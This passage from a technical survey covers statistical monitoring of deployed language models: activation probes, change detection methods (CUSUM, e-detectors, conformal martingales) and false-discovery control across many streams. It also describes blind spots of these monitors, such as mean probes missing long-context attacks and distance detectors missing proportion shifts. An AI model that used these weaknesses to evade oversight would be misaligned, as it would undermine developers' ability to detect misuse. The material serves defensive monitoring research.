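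The researchers trained nearly all the probes on short prompts only, then tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. They made the long benign prompts by adding whole code repositories to coding requests from the short benign test set, so the two benign sets differ in little besides length.

| Probe | False positives, short | False positives, long | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
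| Mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.73% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.34% |

The mean misses almost every long attack because a few harmful tokens barely change an average over hundreds of thousands. The maximum tends to raise false alarms on long conversations, because adding text to the end leaves the scores of earlier tokens the same, so the maximum can rise but never fall. If token scores were independent and normal, the maximum would average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 100 tokens, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million.

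Longer conversations can set off a change alarm even when there is no attack. If a service uses the moving-average probe and a tenth of its benign requests change from short to very long, the share flagged rises from 1.01% to about 2.3%. At 1,000 requests an hour, that is about 23 flags an hour instead of 10, which CUSUM would detect within an hour or two. The rolling attention probe is much more accurate on single prompts, but its false-positive rate still rises by three-quarters on long ones. A developer should therefore record the length of each request and compare requests of similar length.

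Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but raised the training cost 22-fold. Looking for a few suspicious tokens isn't always necessary, though. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from probes that use every token, including the plain mean, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes depends on the whole context.

### A hidden-state distance beside other detectors

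*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares a whole-vector distance with simpler detectors on the same streams, monitoring language models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news story. The whole-vector detector averages the input's final-layer activations, computes the nearest-neighbour distance of that average, and uses CUSUM to accumulate the distance over time. Another detector applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to a risk score, which uses the model's uncertainty and other signals to estimate how likely a decision is to be wrong. A third doesn't use the activations. It applies a chi-squared test to compare how often the model picked each option in its last 50 decisions with the usual frequencies.

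They set each alarm threshold by simulation, so that at most 5% of 200 streams without a shift raised an alarm. Each test stream had 200 normal items followed by 200 shifted ones. In a domain shift, the inputs come from a new subject. In a class-prior shift, the usual kinds of input appear in different proportions. The table gives results for models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| Detector | Domain shifts detected | Class-prior shifts detected | False alarms on new streams |
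|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on distance | 97% / 98% | 0% / 0% | 6% / 5% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on risk score | 97% / 99% | 0% / 0% | 3% / 7% |
| Chi-squared on chosen options | 97% / 94% | 95% / 99% | 6% / 10% |

The nearest-neighbour distance detected a new subject after about 12 items but missed every change in proportions. Saeed and colleagues conclude that detectors based on embeddings cannot catch such shifts, but they tested only the distances of single items. Suppose normal traffic consists of two tight, distant clusters in equal numbers, and the split becomes 80 to 20. Every new item still has close neighbours in the baseline, so its distance stays small. MMD compares whole samples, so on the same vectors it would rise from 0 to about 2 × 0.3² = 0.18.

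The thresholds were also much looser than a busy service would need. A 5% chance of a false alarm in about 400 items would mean roughly three false alarms a day at 1,000 requests an hour.

Little published work applies kernel methods such as MMD to streams of language-model activations. Statisticians are actively developing these methods. For example, *Adaptive online kernel changepoint detection* (2026) cites a kernel version of CUSUM from the same year. The closest application is probably Leong's, which includes an MMD detector on the internal vectors of four safety classifiers, two of them large language models. Leong's main experiment, with 800 streams, used only the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic on the classifiers' scores, and Leong tested MMD on a smaller subset.

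High dimensionality caused a problem in another part of Leong's system, which responds to an alarm by training a classifier to tell old vectors from new ones and using it to reweight the calibration data. For three of the four safety classifiers, the two groups were perfectly separable, which made the weights useless. When there are fewer vectors than dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any two samples, even from the same distribution. Reducing the vectors to 32 dimensions first helped, and this seems a sensible compromise for a distance monitor too.

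### Whether to read the activations at all

Xie, as noted earlier, would treat activations as an optional addition to the visible record. Gao gives a mathematical argument that points the same way. Let O be everything visible when the monitor runs, A the activations and Y the outcome to predict. A frozen model computes A from O by a fixed function, so anyone who knows O could work out A. In the notation of information theory,

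I(Y; A | O) = 0,

which means that A adds no information about Y once O is known. This is the data-processing inequality again, with the model itself doing the processing. The best possible monitor of the text is at least as good as the best possible monitor of the activations.

Developers can't build the best possible text monitor, and the case for probes rests on what they can run with limited computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe takes about a millionth of the computation of a language-model monitor. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best language-model monitor caught 55% of high-stakes cases and the probe caught 43%. Adding 32 examples from the deployment setting improved the probe, and with more examples its AUROC exceeded that of the best monitor that used only prompting. Kramár and colleagues ran a probe first and sent only the uncertain cases to a language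 model. This gave a lower error than the language model alone with about a fiftieth of the computation, though the error bars were wide. Gao accepts that a probe can be useful for these practical reasons.

Gao's proof also assumes that the model stays the same. A test for whether someone has changed the model can't assume this, because a change may alter the function from O to A, so that the same prompt produces different activations. The visible response may change too, but it is only one sample from the model's possible outputs, so the activations can contain evidence that the text lacks.

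It is still unclear how much earlier that evidence appears in practice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two monitors of models during fine-tuning, with different results. One tracked movement along directions associated with character traits and detected significant drift at about the point in training when the model's responses became measurably misaligned. The other, called CANARY, used changes in the model's internal states to look for harmful examples in the training data. The paper reports that when fewer than 7.5% of the examples were harmful, they left no visible trace in the output.

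## False-alarm guarantees when the distributions are unknown

The CUSUM guarantee depends on knowing how the tracked score behaves in normal operation, which the developer can only estimate from a sample of past traffic. Xie also points out that users adapt to earlier responses and that tools create feedback loops, so one score often helps to predict the next. As the earlier examples showed, a small error in the baseline or correlation between windows can make false alarms several times as frequent.

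Newer methods let the developer supply one fact about normal traffic, such as an upper limit on how often scores exceed some threshold, instead of a density. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) built a general method of this kind in *E-detectors*. For many of the settings it covers, they knew of no other rule with any guarantee on the ARL.

### Betting that something has changed

Suppose that in normal operation each request has at most a 1% chance of scoring above a threshold, whatever came before it. A gambler who suspects that the rate has risen to 2% starts with one unit of money and bets everything on each request. Each result multiplies the money by the probability of that result at a 2% rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate. A score above the threshold therefore doubles the money, and any other score multiplies it by 0.98/0.99, a loss of about 1%.

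If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98/0.99) = 1,

and if the rate is lower, the average is below 1. The gambler therefore can't expect to gain while nothing has changed, and a large gain is evidence of a change.

Each multiplier is an e-value, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if there is no change. The gambler's running wealth is an e-process, so if there is no change, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the developer stops, even if that decision depends on the scores so far.

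Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, turns this wealth into an alarm. Without a change, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To prove it, pick any number of requests n, and stop when the wealth first reaches 1/α, or at request n if that comes first. The expected wealth at that moment is at most 1. It is at least 1/α in the cases where it reached the threshold and at least zero in all others, so

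(1/α) × P(wealth reaches 1/α by request n) ≤ 1.

The probability is therefore at most α for every n, however large.

If the rate does rise to 2%, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

0.02 ln(2) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.0039

per request, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two rates. A threshold of one million then takes about ln(1,000,000)/0.0039, or 3,500 requests. At 1,000 requests an hour, that is three and a half hours.

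The proof requires the 1% limit to be correct for every request, given the past, but it doesn't require independent requests or a model of how the scores are distributed.

The developer can also bet on the scores themselves. If each score s lies between 0 and 1 and has an expected value of at most m given the past, then 1 + λ(s − m) is an e-value for any stake λ between 0 and 1/m fixed before the developer sees s. Shin and colleagues used this kind of bet to detect when a basketball team improved. They assumed only that its average margin had been −1 point or worse and that no margin exceeded 80 points. Their rule had an ARL of at least 1,000 games and raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

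### Late changes and the e-detector

A single long bet has the same weakness as a plain running total of log-likelihood ratios, which falls during quiet periods. At a rate of 1%, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth falls by about 0.0031 per quiet request and reaches about −31 after 10,000 of them.

Shin and colleagues avoid this problem with an e-detector, which stakes a new unit of money at every request. If L_n is the multiplier at request n, the total value of all the bets is

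M_n = L_n (M_(n−1) + 1), with M_0 = 0.

When L_n is a true likelihood ratio, this is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic. Replacing M_(n−1) + 1 with the larger of M_(n−1) and 1 gives a version of CUSUM. This version is never larger than the original statistic, so it has the same false-alarm guarantee.

By request n the gambler has staked n units. None of the bets gains on average without a change, so the expected total is at most the expected number of units staked, E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ], at any stopping time τ. The rest is the same as in the proof for Shiryaev-Roberts. If T is the first time that M reaches a threshold b, then

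b ≤ E[M_T] ≤ E[T].

The ARL is therefore at least b. If the ARL is infinite, the claim is true anyway.

With b at one million and 1,000 requests an hour, false alarms come at most about once in six weeks on average. An e-detector also limits early false alarms, as Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows. Applying the same argument to whichever comes first, the alarm or request t, gives

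P(T ≤ t) ≤ t/b.

The chance of a false alarm on the first day, which has 24,000 requests, is therefore at most 2.4%. An ARL alone does not limit this chance, as shown by the earlier example of a rule that raises an alarm at the first window half the time. An e-detector with a threshold of 1,000 would raise an alarm at the first window at most 0.1% of the time. Ramdas also proves a converse, that any alarm rule satisfying this kind of bound at every stopping time is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold.

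The next table compares the two guarantees for a rise from 1% to 2%. Each entry is the approximate number of requests from the change to the alarm, assuming no earlier false alarm. The single bet has a threshold of 20, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. The e-detector has a threshold of one million.

| Quiet requests before the change | Single bet, at most 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm | New bet at every request, ARL of at least 1,000,000 |
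|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | 3,500 |
| 10,000 | 8,700 | 3,500 or fewer |
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 3,500 or fewer |

The e-detector's delay doesn't grow, because one of its bets always starts at the change and older bets can only add to the total. Its guarantee is usually better for a permanent service, because 100,000 requests is only about four days of traffic. The single bet still makes sense when an alarm has such severe consequences that even one false alarm would be a serious failure.

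A developer who wants the stricter guarantee over a long deployment can divide the initial money among gamblers who start at different times. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, tested this on simulated streams of errors from a question-answering service. Their default monitor combines such gamblers with others that adapt their stakes to recent results. When the error rate rose four percentage points above its limit, the median detection delay was 1,094 queries if the rise came after 500 quiet queries and 1,894 if it came after 50,000. A single adaptive gambler that learned from the whole history detected none of the changes that came after 50,000 quiet queries, because its stakes can stay near zero long after a quiet period.

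If the size of the change is unknown, the developer can run several e-detectors, each tuned to a different rate, and average them. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the average is still an e-detector, so the ARL guarantee holds. With four rates, one of which is the correct 2%, the average reaches one million no later than when the 2% detector reaches four million. That detector needs about 350 more requests to reach four million than to reach one million.

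### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale needs no limit on the normal rate, because it compares each new score with the earlier ones. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the standard version. With n earlier scores, the conformal p-value of the new score is

p = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / (n + 1),

where the new score counts as equal to itself and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If four of 99 earlier scores are higher than the new one and none is equal, p lies between 0.04 and 0.05.

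This calculation relies on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the scores is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among all the scores so far, so p is uniform between 0 and 1. If each score joins the comparison set for the next, the successive p-values are also independent. The gambler can therefore bet on p without knowing the distribution of scores. One bet multiplies the wealth by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 when p is uniform. This factor is 1.46 when p is 0.04 and 0.6 when p is 0.9, so the wealth grows if high scores become more common. Ville's inequality then gives the alarm threshold.

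Without exchangeability, the gambler can make money even if nothing has changed in the service. If scores are higher at night than by day, low p-values come in runs every night, and a gambler who notices the first few can profit from the rest. A user who rewords a refused request ten times produces a similar run. The martingale correctly detects that the order of the scores matters, but the developer gets an alarm on an ordinary night. Prinster and colleagues propose a weighted version that adapts to mild changes in the inputs.

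Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models, which seems right for raw traffic. It is easier to defend for stored prompts that the developer sends in random order. Another drawback is that scores from after the change also join the comparison set. If they make up much of the set before the martingale raises an alarm, new scores look ordinary and the evidence stops growing.

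### Conversations and daily cycles

Betting against a limit does not require exchangeability, but dependence between requests can still violate the limit. Suppose that 1% of all requests exceed the threshold, but that after one exceedance the next request in the same conversation has a 30% chance of exceeding it too. The average multiplier for that next request is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.99, or about 1.29. The gambler then profits from runs of high scores in normal traffic, and the guarantee fails even though the overall rate is still 1%.

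One remedy is to place a single bet per conversation, on whether its highest score exceeds the threshold. The limit must then apply to conversations, and the delay depends on how exceedances cluster within them. If each conversation has five requests and exceedances are independent, doubling the rate per request from 1% to 2% raises the share of conversations with an exceedance from 4.9% to 9.6%. Detecting that rise takes about 735 conversations, or 3,700 requests, which is hardly more than before. If the five requests always exceed the threshold together, the share rises only from 1% to 2%, and detection takes about 3,500 conversations, or 17,600 requests. But a monitor that bet on every request would then count the same event five times.

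Conversations also end at different times, so some results arrive late. Dubey and Huo prove that late results don't invalidate the false-alarm guarantee if the delay is independent of the outcome. But long conversations end later and have more chances to exceed the threshold, so it is safer to score each conversation a fixed time after it begins. When one user or automated agent opens many related conversations, the developer may have to group those too.

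Daily cycles need a different remedy because a single limit on the normal rate can delay detection. Suppose the normal rate is 0.6% by day and 1.4% by night, and a change doubles both. The limit has to be at least 1.4% to be correct at night. The new daytime rate of 1.2% is still below that limit, so a change in the morning may go undetected until the evening.

The limit can vary from request to request as long as the developer fixes it in advance. With separate limits for day and night, and bets on a doubling of each, an e-detector with a threshold of one million would take about six hours to detect the change by day and two and a half hours by night. However, the developer needs enough past data to estimate each limit separately, so limits for every hour of the week would need 168 samples.

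### When the baseline is an estimate

Even a small error in the limit can cause many more false alarms. If the true rate in the example is 1.2% instead of 1%, the ARL of the e-detector falls from at least one million requests to about 70,000, by a rough calculation. At 1,000 requests an hour, the service would have a false alarm about every three days instead of every six weeks.

The certified threshold used for single items protects against this error. With 10,000 independent benign requests, setting the threshold at the 84th-highest score gives 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%. But the true rate will typically be about 0.84%, and this gap slows detection. If the rate doubles to 1.68%, the bet against a 1% limit takes about 8,300 requests to reach one million. A developer who knew the original rate was 0.84% could detect the same change in about 4,200 requests.

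A small calibration sample can make the monitor useless for detecting moderate changes. With 1,000 benign requests, the certified threshold is the fifth-highest score, and the true rate of benign requests above it is typically about 0.5%. A shift that doubles this rate only raises it to the 1% limit, so the bets still lose on average. Collecting more benign traffic before monitoring begins therefore shortens the detection delay.

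The developer has to allow for the certificate being wrong. Dubey and Huo prove that the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of two error budgets, one for the bets and one for wrong certificates. If each budget is 5%, the bound is 10%.

Recalibrating after every update adds chances of error. If a developer issues 100 independent certificates at 95% confidence, the probability that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. Dubey and Huo split a single error budget among all the attempts, including those the developer discards. This controls the total probability of error but makes later limits looser. In one of their designs, with a target error rate of 10% and 1,000 calibration questions per attempt, the certified limit rises from 12.1% at the first attempt to 15.0% at the hundredth.

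### A comparison with CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts

Dubey and Huo designed their monitor for retrieval systems, in which a language model answers questions using documents it looks up. The system returns a set of possible answers, and a miss is a set that leaves out the correct one. The monitor uses a betting test to check whether the miss rate has risen above a certified limit.

They compared the betting monitors with the classical rules, CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts, on 2,000 simulated streams of 5,000 queries each. The miss rate stayed at its 10% limit until query 2,000 and then rose. The classical rules were given the true new rate, and their thresholds were set on separate simulated streams, aiming for a 5% chance of a false alarm within 5,000 queries. The betting monitors were not given the new rate, and their 5% limit applied over an unlimited number of queries. The table gives the share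 of streams with an alarm after the change and, in brackets, the median delay in queries. A stream with an alarm before the change counts as a failure to detect it.

| New miss rate | Single adaptive bet | Default mixture of bets | Conformal test martingale | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3% | 60.3% (2,057) | 75.8% (1,625) | 34.3% (1,684) | 91.7% (1,128) | 93.6% (1,123) |
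| 14.6% | 98.7% (1,101) | 97.7% (653) | 97.0% (875) | 98.2% (442) | 98.0% (435) |
| 19.0% | 98.8% (514) | 97.7% (219) | 97.5% (394) | 98.2% (156) | 98.3% (156) |
| 41.0% | 98.8% (139) | 97.7% (28) | 97.5% (135) | 98.7% (24) | 98.5% (24) |

The classical rules were faster throughout and caught many more of the smallest changes. For larger changes, the mixture caught nearly as many, with a delay about 20% to 50% longer. This seems a modest loss for a monitor that isn't given the new rate, though the classical rules would also have been slower with the wrong rate.

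Dubey and Huo also ran streams with no shift for 20,000 queries, keeping the same thresholds. CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts raised false alarms on 19% to 27% of these streams, compared with 2.7% for the single adaptive bet and 4.3% for the mixture. The classical rules' thresholds had been set for 5,000 queries, so their higher rates over 20,000 don't show a defect in the rules. New thresholds lowered those rates to between 3.9% and 6.7%, but setting them took 250 million simulated observations. A developer who can't simulate normal traffic accurately can't set thresholds this way.

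The comparison doesn't show how an e-detector would perform against CUSUM at the same ARL, because all the betting monitors limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm. That guarantee puts them at a disadvantage on a stream of only 5,000 queries.

What to bet on mattered as much as which rule to use. Dubey and Huo also changed the distribution of scores in three ways that left every miss unchanged. The conformal test martingale raised alarms on 14%, 96% and 97% of streams, while the single adaptive bet raised them on 0.3% each time. Most of the martingale's alarms would be useless to a developer who cares only about errors, though it would suit one who wants to know about any shift in the scores.

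They also replayed stored scores from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, on multiple-choice questions. The single adaptive bet raised an alarm on all 210 streams with a harmful shift and on none of the 222 with a harmless shift or no shift. The streams reused the same pools of questions, so they are far from 432 independent tests. To count misses, the monitor also needs the correct answer to every question it bets on. An activation monitor can bet on how often scores exceed a threshold without knowing the correct answers, but a rise in that rate doesn't show whether the users or the model changed, or whether anything harmful happened.

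## Running many monitors at once

A developer with one working monitor soon wants more. Probes for five kinds of misuse, each reading four layers and running separately in five regions, already make 100 streams. Splitting traffic can make a local change much easier to detect. With ten customer groups of equal size, a change in one group adds ten times as much evidence per hour to that group's own stream as to the pooled stream. (If all ten groups change by the same amount, each group's stream gains only a tenth as much evidence as the pooled one.)

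Every extra monitor can raise false alarms. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks a toxicity classifier with seven measures, such as the classifier's uncertainty and the share of comments it labels toxic. The system updates the classifier if any measure exceeds its threshold. If each measure exceeded its threshold in 5% of normal batches, independently of the others, about 30% of normal batches would trigger an update.

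### How false alarms add up

Suppose K independent streams each have an ARL of γ. The time to a false alarm in each stream is roughly exponential, so the time to the first false alarm across all K streams is also roughly exponential, with a mean of about γ/K. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (Xie and Siegmund, 2012) uses this fact to set thresholds. With 100 hourly streams and γ = 1,000, the developer gets a false alarm about every ten hours, compared with about every six weeks for a single stream.

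To restore a combined ARL of γ, each stream needs an ARL of Kγ, which raises CUSUM's threshold from ln(γ) to ln(Kγ). In this example, the threshold rises from 6.9 to 11.5. For a shift of half a standard deviation, which adds 0.125 units of evidence per window, the estimated delay rises from 55 to 92 windows. Both estimates are too high, as before, but their difference of 37 windows is about right. The exact delay is 30.6 windows at an ARL of 1,000, and extrapolating to an ARL of 100,000 gives about 67. Going from 100 streams to 10,000 would add only another 37 windows.

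The γ/K rule fails if early false alarms are common. For example, the earlier rule that raises an alarm at the first window half the time has an ARL of 1,000, but 100 independent copies of it would almost certainly raise a false alarm at the first window. E-detectors prevent this. By Ramdas's bound on early false alarms, K e-detectors with threshold b have at most a Kt/b chance of raising any false alarm in the first t windows, regardless of how the streams depend on each other.

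### One alarm for the whole service

If a change affects many streams at once, using a separate threshold for each one wastes evidence. Suppose 20 independent streams each shift by half a standard deviation. Together they provide 20 × 0.125 = 2.5 units of evidence per window, so a rule that combined exactly those 20 would need only about three windows to detect the change. The developer doesn't know which streams will change, but can still combine evidence across streams to detect that something has changed.

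Halme and Koivunen review several such rules. One, by Yajun Mei, runs CUSUM in every stream and adds up the K results. It works well when many streams change, even if they change at different times. But unaffected streams add noise to the total, which makes the rule slow to detect the change when only one or two streams are affected.

Xie and Siegmund reduce this noise by assuming that a fraction p0 of the streams will change. For each possible start of the change, their mixture rule computes the evidence z in each stream since then, using an estimate of the size of the shift. It then adds up

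ln(1 − p0 + p0·e^z)

over all streams, and raises an alarm if the total for any start reaches a threshold. With p0 = 0.1, a stream with z = 1 contributes only 0.16, while one with z = 5 contributes 2.8, so the rule largely ignores weak evidence.

The table gives average delays from Xie and Siegmund's simulations with 100 independent streams, an ARL of about 5,000 and a shift of one standard deviation in each affected stream. The first rule raises an alarm when the evidence in any single stream is strong enough.

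| Streams affected | Any single stream | Mixture, p0 = 0.1 | Mei's sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 53.2 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 14.2 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 12.6 | 6.7 | 9.6 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The mixture seems the best default of the three when the developer can't predict how widespread a change will be. It is slower than the single-stream rule only when one stream changes. Running two mixtures, one with a small p0 and one with a large p0, reduces this delay. When one stream in 400 shifted by 1.5 standard deviations, the pair took 17.8 windows on average to detect the shift, compared with 23.3 for a single mixture at p0 = 0.1.

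### Naming the streams that changed

A global alarm doesn't show the developer where to look. To investigate, or to restrict a feature in one region, the developer needs a list of the streams that have changed. Let N be the number of streams on the list and V the number of those that have not changed. Statisticians measure the errors in three main ways:

- The family-wise error rate is P(V ≥ 1), the probability of at least one false name.
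- The per-family error rate is E[V], the expected number of false names.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is E[V / max(N, 1)], the expected share of names that are false.

If a list of 20 flagged monitors includes one false alarm, the false share is 5%, but the list still counts as a failure under the family-wise error rate. The false discovery rate (FDR) suits a team that will investigate every flagged monitor anyway. The stricter measures make more sense if each flag triggers a disruptive action, such as switching off a feature.

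Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that any rule with a finite ARL has a worst-case FDR of 100%. If no stream ever changes, such a rule will still eventually name one, with probability 1. If the developer stops to read the list at that moment, every stream on it is a false detection, so the FDR and the family-wise error rate are both 100%. Increasing the ARL from 1,000 windows to a million delays the false alarm but doesn't lower either worst-case rate.

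The worst case is realistic because people normally look at a monitor when it raises an alarm. Most alarms may still be correct if real changes are common, but a worst-case guarantee must also cover a service in which nothing changes.

### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose dividing the error by the expected monitoring time. They call the result error over patience (EOP):

EOP = the largest possible value of (error when monitoring stops) / E[τ],

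where τ is the time at which the developer stops and reads the list. The maximum covers every possible set of change-points and every stopping rule with a finite expected time, including rules that use the scores from all streams.

If the EOP for the FDR is at most α, the FDR is at most α times the expected monitoring time. With α = 1/10,000 and hourly windows, a developer who stops after 500 hours on average has an FDR of at most 5%. The limit rises to 20% at 2,000 hours and reaches 100% at 10,000 hours, where it is no longer informative. To keep the FDR at or below 5% for any report within 30 days, or 720 windows, the developer needs α = 0.05/720, or 1/14,400.

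This guarantee implies an ARL of at least 1/α when nothing changes, and it also covers lists that mix true and false names. Suppose a developer waits until the list has five names, and at most two streams ever change. At least three-fifths of the names are then false, so the expected wait is at least 0.6/α, or 6,000 windows when α is 1/10,000.

An EOP bound limits only an average, so every stream on a particular list may still be a false detection. The bound covers only the streams that the rule flags when it stops, so a dashboard that keeps every stream ever flagged can accumulate more false detections than the bound allows. The theory also assumes that each stream changes at most once. Dandapanthula and Ramdas say that repeated changes would require further work on errors that build up over successive decisions.

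### e-d-Bonferroni and e-d-BH

Dandapanthula and Ramdas give two procedures that satisfy an EOP bound, both using one e-detector per stream. The simpler one, e-d-Bonferroni, flags every stream whose e-detector has reached K/α, where K is the number of streams. With 100 streams and α = 1/10,000, the threshold is one million. This procedure limits the per-family error rate to α times the expected monitoring time.

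The other, e-d-BH, adapts the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the standard way to control the FDR. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates*, had already extended that procedure to data that arrive over time, but only for hypotheses that are either true or false from the start. In e-d-BH, a stream can change at any time. Each window has four steps:

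1. Update the e-detector of every stream.
2. Sort the K values from highest to lowest, and call the r-th of them M_[r].
3. Find the largest r for which M_[r] ≥ K/(αr).
4. Name the r streams with the highest values, or none if no r qualifies.

In the example, a stream on its own needs evidence of one million, but if the evidence in 20 streams rises together, each needs only 50,000. Suppose the four highest values are 1,200,000, 600,000, 340,000 and 200,000, and the rest are near zero. The third is above its threshold of 333,333, but the fourth is below its threshold of 250,000, so e-d-BH flags three streams. e-d-Bonferroni flags only the first.

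Delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. At 0.125 units of evidence per window, lowering the threshold from one million to 50,000 only cuts the estimated delay from 111 windows to 87.

The e-d-BH procedure has an FDR of at most α · E[τ]. If it flags N streams, each has a value of at least K/(αN). Each falsely flagged stream therefore adds 1/N to the false share, which is at most α/K times that stream's value. Summing these contributions, the false share is at most α/K times the total value of the streams that haven't changed. There are at most K such streams, each with an expected value of at most E[τ], which gives the bound. For e-d-Bonferroni, the same argument limits the number of falsely flagged streams instead of their share. Neither proof requires the streams to be independent.

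With e-d-BH, real changes can make false detections more frequent, because each correct detection lowers the threshold for the next one. With e-d-Bonferroni, the expected time to the first false detection is at least 1/α, or 10,000 windows, whatever happens in the other streams. If up to 19 streams change, e-d-BH guarantees an expected time of only 500 windows. One false detection among 20 adds little to the FDR, because the false share is only 5%.

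### Fixed-time and Bayesian alternatives

Some methods control the FDR at times fixed in advance, such as every Monday morning. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (Gandy and Lau, 2012) does this for CUSUM. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) introduces SHEREF, which divides each Shiryaev-Roberts statistic by the number of windows so far and applies the same sorting rule as e-d-BH. SHEREF lets the developer add and remove streams during monitoring, which would help a service whose customers change. But the division makes the threshold on the undivided statistic rise over time. With 100 streams and a 5% target, a single stream's statistic must reach 800,000 after 400 windows and 20 million after 10,000.

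A developer who wants to keep the FDR below a fixed limit at every stopping time can replace the e-detectors with e-processes. This makes the ARL infinite, which avoids the conflict above, but late changes take much longer to detect. With one standard choice of weights, detecting a change at window 10,000 takes up to 18.4 more units of log evidence than with an e-detector. If evidence grows by 0.125 units per window, that means waiting up to 147 more windows.

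Bayesian methods, like Shiryaev's rule for one stream, assume a distribution for the change times. Halme and Koivunen explain that these methods control the false discovery rate (FDR) only on average over that distribution. *Compound Sequential Change-point Detection in Parallel Data Streams* (Chen and Li, 2019) uses a Bayesian approach to limit the share of changed streams among those still running. Its method switches off each stream it flags, so it limits undetected changes rather than false alarms.

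Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared several of these methods by simulating 100 independent normal streams for up to 400 windows. They set α to 0.05/400 to keep the FDR of e-d-BH at or below 5% for any report in that time. The two Bayesian rules were MD-FDR, by Chen, Zhang and Poor, and posterior LFDR, by Lu, Chen and Li. Both used a prior in which each stream had a 50% chance of ever changing and changes came after 100 windows on average. The table describes each rule's first report. In the last three columns, 50 streams shift by half a standard deviation at window 101, and the delay excludes runs with a report before the shift.

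| Rule | FDR, no changes | FDR, 50 changes | Correct names | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 2.7% | 0.3% | 2.05 | 29.3 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 2.7% | 0.3% | 1.07 | 30.0 |
| Gandy and Lau, fixed-time | 90.6% | 62.0% | 1.18 | 11.8 |
| Gandy and Lau, adjusted for 400 windows | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.75 | 37.9 |
| MD-FDR | 2.9% | 0.9% | 2.01 | 27.5 |
| Posterior LFDR | 94.9% | 69.5% | 0.40 | 9.2 |

When no stream had changed, Gandy and Lau's fixed-time method had an FDR of about 5% at each of windows 100, 200 and 400, as intended. But over 400 windows it has many chances to flag a stream by mistake, so a developer who reads the first list it produces will usually find only false alarms.

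Posterior LFDR failed because its assumption about changes was badly wrong. When the simulated changes followed that assumption, its FDR was 3.8%, and its report came 26 windows after the first change, compared with 53 for e-d-BH. A developer with a reliable record of past changes could gain a lot from this rule, but few developers are likely to have such a record. The same wrong assumption did little harm to MD-FDR, because that rule requires odds of about 2,000 to 1 before naming a single stream.

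The first report usually names only one or two changed streams correctly, so Dandapanthula and Ramdas also measured how long it took to name 80% of them. e-d-BH took 77 windows when 50 streams changed and 85 when ten did, while e-d-Bonferroni took 112 and 104. SHEREF was faster than both, at 68 windows for 50 changes and 77 for ten, because its threshold is lower until window 400. However, its guarantee doesn't cover a developer who stops at the first alarm, and its chance of a false alarm within 400 windows when nothing changed was 5.9%, compared with 3.1% for the other two. Separate monitors with no correction for the number of streams took 68 windows for 50 changes and 61 for ten, but their chance of a false alarm was 97%.

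If the developer only needs to know that something has changed, global rules can be much faster. The average delays below are from another simulation, with 50 streams, a shift of 0.4 standard deviations and an ARL of about 1,000.

| Rule | 5 streams change | 25 streams change |
|---|---|---|
| e-d-BH | 43.6 | 26.8 |
| Mei's sum | 37.2 | 8.0 |
| Xie and Siegmund's mixture | 33.9 | 9.1 |

The main reason is that e-d-BH lowers its threshold only in proportion to the number of streams it names, while the global rules add logarithms, which is equivalent to multiplying the evidence. If 25 independent streams each have a likelihood ratio of 20, the ratios sum to 500, but their product is 20^25. A rule that names streams can't use that product, because strong evidence that 24 streams have changed is not evidence that the 25th has.

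The mixture was faster but raised a false alarm before window 101 in about 9% of runs, compared with under 3% for e-d-BH, even though both had an ARL of about 1,000. A developer could use a global rule for the first alarm and then e-d-BH to identify which streams had shifted, as long as the two share one budget for false alarms.

### Probes that read the same activations

Activation monitors are rarely independent. Probes for related concepts, or for the same concept at neighbouring layers, tend to rise and fall together.

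For separate monitors, positive correlation usually makes the correction too strict, because false alarms tend to coincide. With 100 copies of the same probe, the combined ARL is γ rather than γ/K, so the higher threshold adds 37 windows of unnecessary delay. Xie and Siegmund saw a milder effect when they ran two mixtures on the same data and got a higher ARL than the correction implied.

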